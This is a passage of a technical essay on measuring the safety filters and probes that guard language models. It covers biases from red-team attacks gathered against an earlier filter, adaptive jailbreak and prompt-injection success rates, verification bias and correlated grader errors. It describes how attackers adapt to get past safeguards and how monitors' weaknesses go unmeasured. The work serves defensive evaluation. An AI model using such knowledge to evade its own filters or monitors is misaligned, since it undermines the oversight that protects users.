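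Selecting a seed is legitimate because the team will deploy one particular probe, and some seeds do give better probes than others. But the selected probe's validation score is inflated, and a design that got 50 attempts has an unfair advantage over one that got five. Fregonara and colleagues cite Picard (2021), who tried up to 10,000 seeds on standard image tasks. The typical variation was small, but it was easy to find seeds that did much better or worse than average.

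The Google team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program, building on the versions that score best. The system can try far more versions than a person could. This is adaptive reuse because each new probe design depends on earlier scores, so a bound for a fixed list of designs doesn't apply. The bound for exact scores would be useless after a few dozen rounds. The team could reduce the problem by giving the search coarser scores, as the Ladder does, or by drawing a new validation set partway through.

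The Google researchers kept a separate test set. If neither the seed selection nor the automated search used it, the chosen probe's test score is not inflated the way its validation score is, no matter how many thousands of versions the search tried. The ordinary confidence interval is then valid for that probe.

But a clean test score doesn't improve the choice of probe. If the search picked a probe that was merely lucky on the validation set, its test score will be disappointing, but the search may already have discarded the better probe. Comparing many finished probes on the test set and deploying the best one also inflates the winner's score again, though only the probes in that comparison contribute. With ten equally good probes, 500 harmful outputs and a recall of 90%, the inflation would be at most about two percentage points. A test set from the same sources as the validation data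 also can't show how well the probe will work on different data, which Google tested separately.

The test set also loses its value if the team acts on the results. Suppose the chosen probe does badly on long prompts in the test set, so the team changes the design and tests it again on the same set. The new probe depends on the test set, and after several such rounds the test score has the same problem as the validation score. The team then needs outputs that it hasn't used for any earlier decision.

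## Attacks collected against an earlier filter

Outputs that no developer has used before can still favour one candidate, because the people who wrote the attacks were usually trying to get past a particular filter.

Suppose filter A stops 95% of attacks and filter B stops 90%. While A is guarding the generator, red-teamers make 1,000 attempts that would each draw a harmful answer if nothing blocked them. A stops 950. The team saves only the 50 that got through, perhaps because red-teamers report only their successes, and later scores both filters on those 50. A stops none of them, so its measured recall is 0%. If B's misses are unrelated to A's, B stops 45 of them, so its measured recall is 90% even though it is the worse filter.

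B's score on this sample is the chance that B stops an attack that A missed, which depends on how much their errors overlap. With a true recall of 90%, B stops only about half of the 50 attacks that A missed if the correlation between their misses is 0.3. With the same recall, B scores 0%, as A does, if it misses all 50 of those attacks and 50 others.

A set of harmless outputs can have the same problem. If a team builds the set from the complaints of users whom filter A wrongly blocked, A will have a false-positive rate of 100% on that set.

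### Saving the blocked attempts too

The obvious fix is to save all 1,000 attempts and generate answers afterwards for any prompts that A blocked. A then scores 95% and B scores 90%. These scores are correct as long as the red-teamers would have made the same 1,000 attempts against any filter.

Red-teamers would probably have written different attacks against a different filter, because they see which attempts fail and change the next ones. In Anthropic's programme, Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers access to the guarded model and set eight target questions. The reward grew with the number of questions a single strategy could answer, up to $35,000 in the later rounds. Someone who got past the filter on one question therefore had a strong reason to try the same approach on the other seven, which added more attacks of a kind the filter missed.

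Suppose the red-teamers make another 1,000 attempts using what they learned from the first 1,000. A stops only 70% of the new attempts, while B stops 88%, slightly fewer than before because it shares a few of A's weaknesses. Over all 2,000 attempts, A scores 82.5% and B scores 89%, so the worse filter gets the higher score even though the team has saved everything. If B had been in place, the red-teamers would have aimed their second 1,000 attempts at B's weaknesses instead.

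A team that records the order of attempts can look at each person's earliest attempts separately, since those involve the least feedback. But people who attacked filter A last year will remember what worked.

### Why the bias also affects similar filters

The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who keep attacking filter A end up with attempts that A is unusually likely to miss.
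2. Filter B misses some of the same attempts as A, but not all of them.
3. A sample of these attempts therefore lowers A's score more than B's, and it also lowers the scores of filters that closely resemble A.

The bias is largest when the attackers adapted well to A and B works quite differently. If B is a near copy of A, the sample is about equally hard for both and the comparison is fair.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested for this bias in language-understanding benchmarks. Models had become so good at the standard tests that researchers were making harder ones. They either removed questions that an existing model, which the paper calls the adversary, answered easily, or asked people to write questions it would get wrong.

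The researchers used 18 pretrained models and four datasets. In two datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The other two contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense. For each adversary, an algorithm called AFLite trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the training questions. It removed the test questions that enough of these classifiers answered correctly, then repeated the process until a round removed very few. The researchers separately trained all 18 models for each task and ranked them on the remaining questions.

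When a model was tested on questions selected using an adversary with the same pretrained base, it nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose. This happened even though the two models had been trained separately for the task. A candidate filter that is a retrained version of the incumbent will probably fall in a similar way.

The rankings also changed when the adversary and the tested model had different bases. Some of this was probably noise. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% on the questions selected with the strongest adversary. Guessing gets about 33%, so the scores were close together and a few questions could change the order. But noise alone should have raised some of the lower-ranked models when the adversary shared their base, and none of them rose.

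The closest parallel to red-teaming is ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote questions and saw whether each one fooled a model. The model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. In the later rounds, most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested scored near chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. They consider this evidence inconclusive because only two of their 18 models had served as adversaries for human writers.

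A deliberate attack can also single out one model. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) altered questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, without changing their meaning. Some changes affected one model's score but barely affected the others', which was enough to alter the ranking. The study doesn't show how often red-teamers produce such selective items unintentionally.

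### Two very different results for safety filters

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran nearly the ideal experiment for this question and found almost no effect. They put seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The safeguards included a guard model (a text classifier), two probes and a system prompt that encourages refusals. The researchers used an automated search to attack each safeguard and the unguarded model, using the same 100 harmful requests, and then tested every safeguard on all 800 resulting prompts.

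The guard model stopped nearly every prompt. With it excluded, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were written to defeat and 69.5% of the time against the others. Across the full table of success rates, the origin of the prompts explained 0.7% of the variance and the safeguard under test explained 97.7%. Without the guard model, those figures were 8.5% and 66.7%.

However, four of the seven safeguards blocked at most 30 of the 800 prompts and otherwise left the model's answers unchanged, so the searches against them had almost nothing to adapt to. Each search against a safeguard also started from prompts produced by the search against the unguarded model, so the eight sets were probably similar from the start. The advantage was larger for the system prompt, at nine points.

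The guard model most resembles a filter that a company would rely on. It let through three of the 100 prompts written against it and eight of the other 700 (about 1%). The higher rate for prompts written against it fits the argument, but three prompts are too few to establish a difference, and Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this comparison only once.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested four guard models that read both images and text, using harmless images altered to trigger false alarms. The attacks succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the model they were made for, and 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the others. On a stored sample of such images, the model the attacker had targeted would come last by a wide margin. The paper attributes the difference in success rates to the models' different vision encoders, the parts that turn an image into numbers.

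Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that an attack on one generator is more likely to work on a second if it is strong against the first and the two models represent text in similar ways. If the same holds for filters, it will matter little which filter the attacks were collected against when the candidates are closely related, but it will matter more when a team compares a strong text classifier with a probe.

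### The probe and the text classifiers at Anthropic

When Anthropic made this kind of comparison, its two text classifiers ranked the stored exchanges more similarly than the probe and the small classifier did.

Cunningham and colleagues don't say which filter, if any, guarded the model when the red-teamers produced these exchanges. But the three systems they red-teamed before the final one all consisted of text classifiers. If the stored exchanges came from similar rounds, the attackers had been adapting to filters related to two of the three candidates.

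Including attacks collected against an earlier text classifier could be enough to make two new text classifiers' misses correlate more with each other than with a probe's. Suppose half the stored attacks came from people facing no filter, and all three candidates miss 5% of these. The other half came from people attacking a text classifier, and here both text-classifier candidates miss 40% while the probe misses 10%. Suppose also that the candidates' misses are unrelated within each half. Across the whole sample, the two text classifiers' misses have a correlation of 0.18, while the correlation between the probe's misses and either text classifier's is only 0.04. The text classifiers' misses are more correlated because both do badly on the same half of the sample.

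These numbers are invented, and a different sample could have the opposite effect. If the team had kept only attacks that a text classifier missed, similar classifiers would give nearly all of them low scores. Differences in ranking would then be mostly noise, which could make the correlation between the text classifiers lower than usual.

The origin of the attacks may have contributed to the finding, but the paper doesn't establish that it did. Probes and text classifiers use different information, which is reason enough to expect different errors. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by recalculating the correlations on attacks against a model with no filter. If the probe still correlated less with the text classifiers than they did with each other, the attackers' adaptation to text classifiers couldn't be the whole explanation.

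The attack success rates have the same uncertainty, since the probe might have done worse if the red-teamers had spent as long attacking probes.

### Filters that nobody has attacked yet

A new filter can seem strong only because nobody has looked for its weaknesses. Suppose every filter a team builds stops 95% of the attacks aimed at other filters and 80% of those aimed at itself. On a stored sample of attacks aimed at the current filter, that filter scores 80% and each new candidate scores 95%. The team switches to a new filter, attackers adjust, and recall falls back to 80%. The team could repeat this every year and report a 15-point gain each time without improving its protection.

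An attack is adaptive if the attacker adjusts it to the filter being tested. A stored attack can be adaptive only towards the filter that was in place when someone wrote it, not towards a new candidate. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes helped Google to deploy filters for Gemini, found that their best probes did about as well on a weighted average of their test sets as language-model classifiers that need much more compute. But they also report that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

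Even without adaptation, their results depended heavily on where the attacks came from. They tested their filters on 17,108 prompts made with publicly known jailbreaks and on 431 prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise an attack. The rewriting took a single step, with no feedback from the filters in the comparison. These are the shares of attacks that three of the filters missed:

| Filter | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
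|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions for judging | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| The probe selected for further tests | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| An early probe from the automated search | 42.28% | 28.07% |

The selected probe did best on the known jailbreaks and worst on the rewritten attacks. A team that had stored only one of these sets would have misjudged the probe's performance on the other.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found an even larger reversal. One of their safeguards blocked all 100 prompts from one automated attack and none of 100 from another. Their guard model let 3% of attacks succeed under the main search but 19% under a different method with one-thirtieth of the search budget. Stored results from the main search alone would have made the guard model look much stronger than it was.

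Other researchers have measured the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks let up to 50% of adaptive attacks succeed.

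Adaptive attacks don't always do better than fixed ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared them in 24 cases, using three attack methods against each of eight defences, and the adaptive version did worse in eight. In some of those eight, attacks developed against the undefended model worked better than those developed against the defended one, perhaps because a search that keeps failing gets little useful feedback. An adaptive test may therefore find few successes because the search was poor or because the filter is good.

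Combining filters doesn't avoid the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards separately, without the guard model, and found that all six failed on 47% of the requests. When they attacked the six together as one system, 57% of the attacks succeeded, so the separate results had overstated the combined system's safety.

### What a biased sample can still show

Giving every candidate filter the same stored attacks does not make the test neutral. Similarly, an exam made up only of questions that one student got wrong last year is unfair to that student, even if every student sits the same exam.

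The reply is stronger when the candidates differ equally from the earlier filter. If a team is choosing between two new probes and all its attacks came from people trying to get past a text classifier, neither probe has an obvious advantage. Results on those attacks may overstate how well both probes would work in use but still rank them correctly.

If the incumbent filter beats a new candidate on attacks that people developed against the incumbent, the team can be fairly confident in the result, because the sample was probably biased against the incumbent. If the new candidate wins, the team can't tell how much of its lead comes from that bias.

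Stored attacks can also catch regressions, cases in which a new version of a filter misses an attack that an older version stopped. Suppose a red-teamer finds a way past the current filter, the team fixes the problem, and a later version trained on different data misses the same attack. Testing the later version on the stored attack reveals the failure with almost no extra work. The attack still matters even though it was made against an older filter, because anyone who still has it could use it again.

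If a filter misses a stored attack, that is good evidence of a real weakness, provided the label is right. High recall is weaker evidence of strength, because it covers only attacks that people devised against an earlier filter.

### Pooling, splitting and leaving out

If the team recorded which filter was in place for each attack, it can reduce the bias. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 attacks:

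| Filter in place when people wrote the attacks | Number of attacks | A's recall | B's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 80% | 92% |
| B | 100 | 96% | 78% |
| None | 300 | 97% | 94% |

Over the whole sample, A scores 86.7% and B scores 91.2%. B leads mainly because most of the attacks came from people attacking A. If the team gives each of the three origins equal weight, A scores 91% and B scores 88%.

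Pooling attacks from several incumbents therefore helps, but only if the incumbents are different enough. Attacks on three text classifiers contain no attempts to beat a probe, however many the team collects. The result also depends on the weights, and no set of weights is obviously right. Phang and colleagues suggest pooling adversaries as a partial remedy for benchmarks, but point out that it would cost much more and would still select too many questions whose labels people dispute.

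Reporting results by origin avoids the choice of weights. In the table, each filter does worst on the attacks aimed at it, which the overall scores don't show. But the groups of attacks usually differ in other ways too. Between Anthropic's red-teaming rounds, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight target questions, changed the rewards and started giving participants sample questions with grading rubrics. A filter might do worse on the later attacks because the questions were harder or the red-teamers were better informed. Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this by using the same requests and search method for every safeguard, which is easier with automated attacks than with people.

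The team can also leave out the attacks aimed at either filter in a comparison. On the remaining 300 attacks, which were collected with no filter in place, A leads by 97% to 94%. With 300 attacks instead of 1,000, the standard error is about 80% larger if the filters disagree equally often, so a three-point lead may no longer be clear. Scoring each filter on everything except the attacks aimed at it would keep more data, but A would then be scored on 400 attacks and B on 900, with a different mix of attacks, so the comparison would no longer be paired.

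Phang and colleagues found that the penalty extends to models with the same base, so the team should also leave out attacks collected against models that share a candidate's base. If A is the fifth version of a text classifier, this could rule out nearly every attack the team has.

Leaving out these attacks makes the comparison fairer, but it no longer tests the filters against people who are trying to beat them. A filter in use will face such people, so the most relevant figures in the table are A's 80% on attacks aimed at A and B's 78% on attacks aimed at B. Even those are hard to compare, because A's attackers may have had months and B's only a week. A new candidate has no such figure until someone attacks it.

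## Missing and mistaken labels

The calculations so far assume that every row of the score table has a correct label. A label may be missing because the incumbent filter blocked the prompt, leaving no output to judge, or because nobody has judged the saved output. A label may also be wrong because a person or grader misjudged the output. Each of these problems can favour one candidate over another, and each needs a different repair.

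### Prompts the incumbent filter blocked

Suppose a team has 1,000 stored attack prompts, and the current filter blocked 400 of them before the generator could answer. Of the other 600 answers, 60 are harmful. A new output filter catches 54 of those, for a recall of 90%. If the generator would have given a harmful answer to all 400 blocked prompts, the new filter's recall over the whole set could be anywhere from 12% (54/460) to 99% (454/460), depending on how many of those answers it would catch. The team can't narrow this range using the stored data, but it could generate the 400 missing answers with the current filter turned off for only $40, at ten cents each, plus the cost of labelling.

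A label for the prompt is a poor substitute for a label for the output. Counting every blocked prompt as a harmful output would take even less work, but it would overstate how many harmful outputs the incumbent filter stopped. In Microsoft's benchmark, Hu and colleagues had 618 harmful prompts, and only 37 of them drew a harmful response. Another nine harmful responses came from harmless prompts. One of those prompts was a sentence about the thumbscrew as a historical torture instrument, and GPT-4 replied by describing how it crushed fingers and broke bones.

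### Outputs that nobody has labelled

Suppose a team has 10,000 saved outputs, of which 200 are harmful. Filter A, which was already in use, flagged 300 outputs, and people labelled only those. Filter B, a new candidate, also flags 300.

| Which filter flags them | Outputs | Harmful | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 140 | 110 | yes |
| Only A | 160 | 40 | yes |
| Only B | 160 | 50 | no |
| Neither | 9,540 | 0 | no |

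If the team counts unlabelled outputs as harmless, it knows of 150 harmful outputs. A flagged all of them and B flagged 110, so recall appears to be 100% for A and 73% for B. The true values are 75% for A (150/200) and 80% for B (160/200). The team also counts the 50 harmful outputs that only B found as false alarms, so B appears to have 190 false alarms instead of 140. B therefore appears worse than A on both recall and false alarms, although it is better on both.

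Dropping the unlabelled rows doesn't help. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a medical paper on comparing several screening tests, calls this complete case analysis. On the 300 labelled rows, the two recalls are still 100% and 73%, and A's false-positive rate is 100% because A flagged all of them.

The team can correct the ranking by labelling the 160 outputs that only B flagged. It then finds that B caught 160 harmful outputs and A caught 150. If *x* of the remaining 9,540 outputs are harmful, the recalls are 150/(200 + *x*) for A and 160/(200 + *x*) for B, so B has the higher recall on this sample whatever *x* is. This doesn't show that B would do better on another sample, because the disagreements on harmful outputs split only 50 to 40 in B's favour, and McNemar's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.34.

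Recall itself is still unknown. In this example *x* is zero, but the team can't know that without labelling some of the outputs that neither filter flagged. If it labels 300 of them at random and finds nothing harmful, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1%, or about 95 harmful outputs. A's recall could then be as low as 51% and B's as low as 54%. If it labels 3,000 at random and still finds nothing harmful, these lower limits rise to 72% and 76%.

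### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes it in the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which gives the definite answer, only when a man's PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers learn little about how many men below it have cancer.

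Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983. It takes the share of sick people among the verified patients with a given test result, and applies that share to the unverified patients with the same result. For filters, the calculation is

estimated harmful outputs = outputs with this result × (harmful among the labelled ones / number labelled)

Suppose the team labels a random 32 of the 160 outputs that only B flagged and finds that 10 are harmful. The estimated number of harmful outputs in the group is 160 × 10/32 = 50, which is correct even though the team labeled only a fifth of the outputs.

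The correction assumes that, among outputs with the same test results, the chance that someone labelled an output doesn't depend on whether it is harmful. Choosing which outputs to label at random guarantees this. If people instead labelled unflagged outputs only after a user complained, the labelled ones will contain far more harm than the rest, and scaling up their share will greatly overstate the number of missed attacks. The correction also needs some labels in every group, so it can't fix the original comparison of A and B, where nobody had labelled any output that A allowed.

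With several tests, the same calculation applies to each combination of results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does this for three screening tests, which have eight combinations. Forty filters have about a trillion, so a filter team would have to group outputs more coarsely, such as by how many filters flagged each one. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a breast cancer test, extends the method to a third test result, "suspect". This would suit a filter that can allow an output, block it or send it for review.

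The correction works badly when a test misses few cases, as the PSA paper's title also says. Suppose ten harmful outputs got past both filters, and the team labels a random 10% of the outputs that neither flagged. About 35% of the time, the team will find none of the ten and estimate that there are none. About 26% of the time, it will find at least two and estimate twenty or more. This particularly affects good filters, because they miss few attacks.

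### Pooling in search-engine tests

Researchers who compare search engines have the same difficulty. A test collection can contain a million documents, too many for people to judge for every query. The organisers instead take the top results from each participating system, perhaps a hundred per query, and have people judge this pool. They count everything outside the pool as irrelevant.

Pooling bias puts systems built later at a disadvantage. Every participating system adds the documents it finds to the pool, but a system built later does not, so any relevant document that it alone finds counts as a mistake, like the 50 harmful outputs that only B caught.

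Zobel (1998) measured the bias against systems that hadn't contributed to the pool of judged documents. He removed the documents that only one system had contributed, then rescored that system as if it had arrived later. He concluded that comparisons between systems were reliable in the collections he studied, but that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents, so measured recall was too high. Buckley and colleagues (2007) found a collection where the problem was worse. When a collection grows and the pool doesn't, the relevant documents in the pool tend to be those that contain the words in the query's title. A system that finds relevant documents in another way then gets too little credit.

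If the only labelled outputs were those flagged by text classifiers, the known harmful outputs might be mostly those with alarming words. A probe that catches disguised attacks would get no credit for them until someone labelled the outputs it flagged.

A team can run Zobel's test on its own labels. In the example, removing the labels from outputs that only B flagged lowers B's recall from 80% to 73%. A future candidate that differs from A and B as much as B differs from A could lose a similar amount of recall. The simplest protection is to label the outputs that only the new candidate flags before comparing scores.

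### Labelling some outputs at random

A random sample of the unflagged outputs is useful for every later candidate as well as the current ones. If the team labels each output *i* with a known probability *p*ᵢ, it can estimate the total number of harmful outputs as

*H* = Σ *y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ

where the sum covers the labelled outputs and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. This is the inverse-propensity weighting used for logged actions, but here the team sets the probabilities itself.

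The precision of *H* depends on the selection probabilities. If the team selects outputs independently, the variance of *H* is the sum of (1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ over the harmful outputs. Suppose the 9,540 unflagged outputs contain 20 harmful ones. Labelling one in twenty at random takes about 477 labels and gives a standard error of 19.5, almost as large as the true count of 20.

The filters' scores can help the team choose which outputs to label, because an output just below the threshold is more likely to be harmful than one with a score near zero. Suppose 18 of the 20 harmful outputs are among the 540 with the highest scores. The team could label half of those 540 and 207 of the other 9,000, which takes the same number of labels and gives a standard error of about 10. But each harmful output found among the low scorers would add about 43 to the estimate. The team still needs to sample the low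 scorers to learn about attacks that every candidate misses by a wide margin.

### When people disagree about the label

Some outputs have no label that everyone would accept. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* uses an output's harmfulness as its example of a subjective judgement, which may need several annotators.

Two annotators independently labelled 571 of the 1,250 records in Microsoft's benchmark, then resolved each disagreement through discussion with two more reviewers. One of the original annotators labelled the other 679 records using instructions clarified during those discussions. This is a sensible way to save money, but any personal labelling habits of that annotator affect more than half of the benchmark.

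*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports results separately for items on which all the human raters agreed and items on which they split. A filter team should do the same. In the example, B alone caught 50 harmful outputs and A alone caught 40. Suppose the raters had been unanimous on 60 of these 90 outputs, with each filter catching 30, and had split on the other 30, with B catching 20 and A catching 10. B's whole lead would then come from disputed cases. Collecting more outputs wouldn't settle which filter is better, because the answer depends on where the team draws the line between harmful and harmless.

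### Grader error when harm is rare

Few teams can afford to pay people to label every output, so they use graders. If few outputs are harmful, even a grader that looks accurate can be wrong about many of the outputs it flags as harmful. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and the grader has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 of the 100 harmful outputs and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of the 194 outputs it flags (49%) are harmful.

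A perfect filter would flag only the 100 outputs that really are harmful. The labels mark 194 outputs as harmful, and the filter would flag 95 of those, so its measured recall would be 49%. Readers could wrongly conclude that the filter performs poorly.

The grader's mistakes distort comparisons less when they are unrelated to the filters' mistakes. If two filters have the same true false-positive rate, but one catches 92 of the 100 harmful outputs and the other catches 90, the grader's false labels add about the same number of apparent catches to each. The better filter still scores higher on average, but its lead shrinks from two percentage points to about one. Such mistakes therefore hide real differences more often than they create false ones.

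### Mistakes that a filter shares with the grader

The ranking can be wrong when one candidate filter makes the same mistakes as the grader. This might happen if a team fine-tunes the filter from a small model and grades with a larger model from the same family.

This example uses the same 10,000 outputs and the same grader. Filters C and D each catch 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones, so they are equally good. C comes from the grader's model family. It misses all five of the harmful outputs that the grader misses, and the grader also mislabels 60 of the 99 harmless outputs that C flags. D's mistakes are unrelated to the grader's. It catches 86 of the 95 harmful outputs that the grader labels correctly, and the grader mislabels only one of the harmless outputs that D flags.

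| | Filter C | Filter D |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 90% | 90% |
| True false-positive rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Flags that the grader labels harmful | 90 + 60 = 150 | 86 + 1 = 87 |
| Measured recall | 77% | 45% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 0.4% | 1.0% |

C appears to be far better on both measures. Adding more outputs would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

These numbers are invented, but researchers have found that language models do share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

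Kim and colleagues then used models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key for the other models. Each judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. A mediocre grader may likewise underrate a very good safety filter.

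Harm labels have only one possible wrong value, so two systems that are both wrong about an output always agree. The important question is how often they are wrong about the same outputs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* for models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, a general test, and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. On RewardBench, all three were wrong 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

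A majority vote of several judges therefore helps less than it seems to. By the design-effect formula, *n* judges with an average error correlation ρ provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is 1.4 for these three judges on RewardBench. Using another company's model may not help much either. The average correlation on RewardBench was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open model, but the small models were right on just 66% of the pairs.

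Rao and Callison-Burch provide evidence closer to a comparison of filters and graders. They tested Jev, the classifier discussed earlier as a safety filter, and a similar model called Decider. Three language-model judges scored the same 5,003 items, which included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the mistakes, so paying for a stronger grader may not solve the problem.

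None of these items involved judging whether an output was dangerous. Most required a rating on a scale, and human raters may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down for the machines. The overlap in errors could be smaller for harm labels with a clear rubric, but it is large enough here that a team shouldn't assume a filter and a grader err independently just because one is a classifier and the other writes out its reasoning.

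### Training a filter on the grader's examples

A filter can also learn the grader's preferences from its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the trained copies against one another.

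They measured how much higher a judge rated its own student than the two judges rated it on average. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess averaged 24% with one small model and 28% with the other. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16% and 22%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so the effect doesn't appear with every pair. The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the judge and was stronger for subjective questions.

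The students were chatbots, and the judges may have scored familiar wording or formatting higher. A filter returns only a score, so it can't benefit that way. But a filter trained on examples that the grader's model wrote and labelled will probably learn that model's boundary between harmful and harmless. For example, if a Claude model graded the stored outputs, Anthropic's filters, which learn from synthetic examples, could have an advantage over an outside filter trained on human labels. Comparisons among Anthropic's own candidate filters would be less biased if they all learned from similar examples.

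### How Microsoft and Goodfire checked their graders

Hu and colleagues checked their grader for rewritten responses on the 117 rewrites that reached users, all of which people had labeled safe. The grader rated 114 as safe and three as low severity, which is below the study's threshold for harm, so its ratings matched the human labels on all 117.

The agreement on all 117 rewrites shows that the grader rarely labels safe rewrites as harmful. As Hu and colleagues point out, it can't show whether the grader can detect a harmful rewrite, because there weren't any. A program that labelled everything as safe would also have agreed on all 117.

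For ToxicChat, the grader took a majority vote of three judges, two using GPT-4.1 and one using GPT-4.1 mini. It flagged 87.8% of the prompts that people had labelled toxic (its recall), and 83.6% of the prompts it flagged had that human label (its precision). People had labelled 746 of the 5,654 prompts as toxic, so these figures imply that the grader wrongly flagged about 128 of the other 4,908, or 2.6%.

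The study then used the same grader on responses, without human labels to check it. It labelled 75 of 5,654 responses as harmful, or 1.3%. If its false-positive rate had still been 2.6%, it would have produced about 147 harmful labels even if every response had been safe. Its error rates on responses must therefore differ from those on prompts, and nobody has measured them. The finding that response filtering gave users more useful answers on ToxicChat probably holds, because it is based on hundreds of turns. The counts of harmful responses that reached users are much less certain, since all of them come from those 75 labels.

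Hu and colleagues also replayed 150,454 real requests from two days of traffic. Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading them, so all the labels came from a grader. Removing the prompt filter raised the share of shown responses labeled harmful from 0.0785% to 0.0798%, or from about 118 responses to 120. A grader with a false-positive rate of 0.08% would produce about that many harmful labels even if all the traffic were harmless.

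Sometimes a grader returns no usable label, for example because the call fails. The ToxicChat pipeline counts such an output as harmful, so failures can't make a system look safer. This is cautious when measuring one system, but in a comparison it penalises whichever filter allowed the output. A team should therefore report how many labels were missing and check that the winner doesn't depend on them.

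### Correcting the grader's error rates

People can label a small part of the sample to measure the grader's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a measured rate using the grader's sensitivity *q*₁ (its recall) and its specificity *q*₀ (the share of harmless outputs it labels correctly). If the grader labels a share *p* of outputs as harmful, the corrected share is

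(*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the earlier example, *p* is 1.94%, *q*₀ is 99% and *q*₁ is 95%. The formula gives 0.94/0.94 = 1%, the true share.

But the result is very sensitive to *q*₀ when harm is rare. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless outputs and find that the grader mislabelled ten. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the corrected share of harmful outputs could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%. This is why *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calls for confidence intervals that include uncertainty in both the human-labelled set and the test set.

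The formula also fails for a filter that shares the grader's mistakes. Filter C flagged 189 outputs, and the grader labelled 150 of them as harmful. Using the grader's overall error rates, the corrected number is (150 − 0.01 × 189)/0.94, or about 158. The sample contains only 100 harmful outputs, so C's recall would be 158%. This happens because the grader's false-positive rate is 1% overall but 61% on the harmless outputs that C flags. The same calculation gives a recall of 91% for D, which is nearly right.

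*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this kind of shared calibration and recommends measuring *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 separately for each system compared. If the values clearly differ, the same correction can't be used for both. The paper adds that even a small remaining bias can produce a false winner when the systems are nearly tied.

### Prediction-powered inference

A more flexible method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. It starts with the average of the grader's labels over the large set, then adds the average difference between human and grader labels on the small set:

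estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃*ᵢ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*(*X*ᵢ))

Here *f* is the result according to the grader, *Y* is the result according to people, *N* is the number of outputs that only the grader labelled, and *n* is the number that people also labelled.

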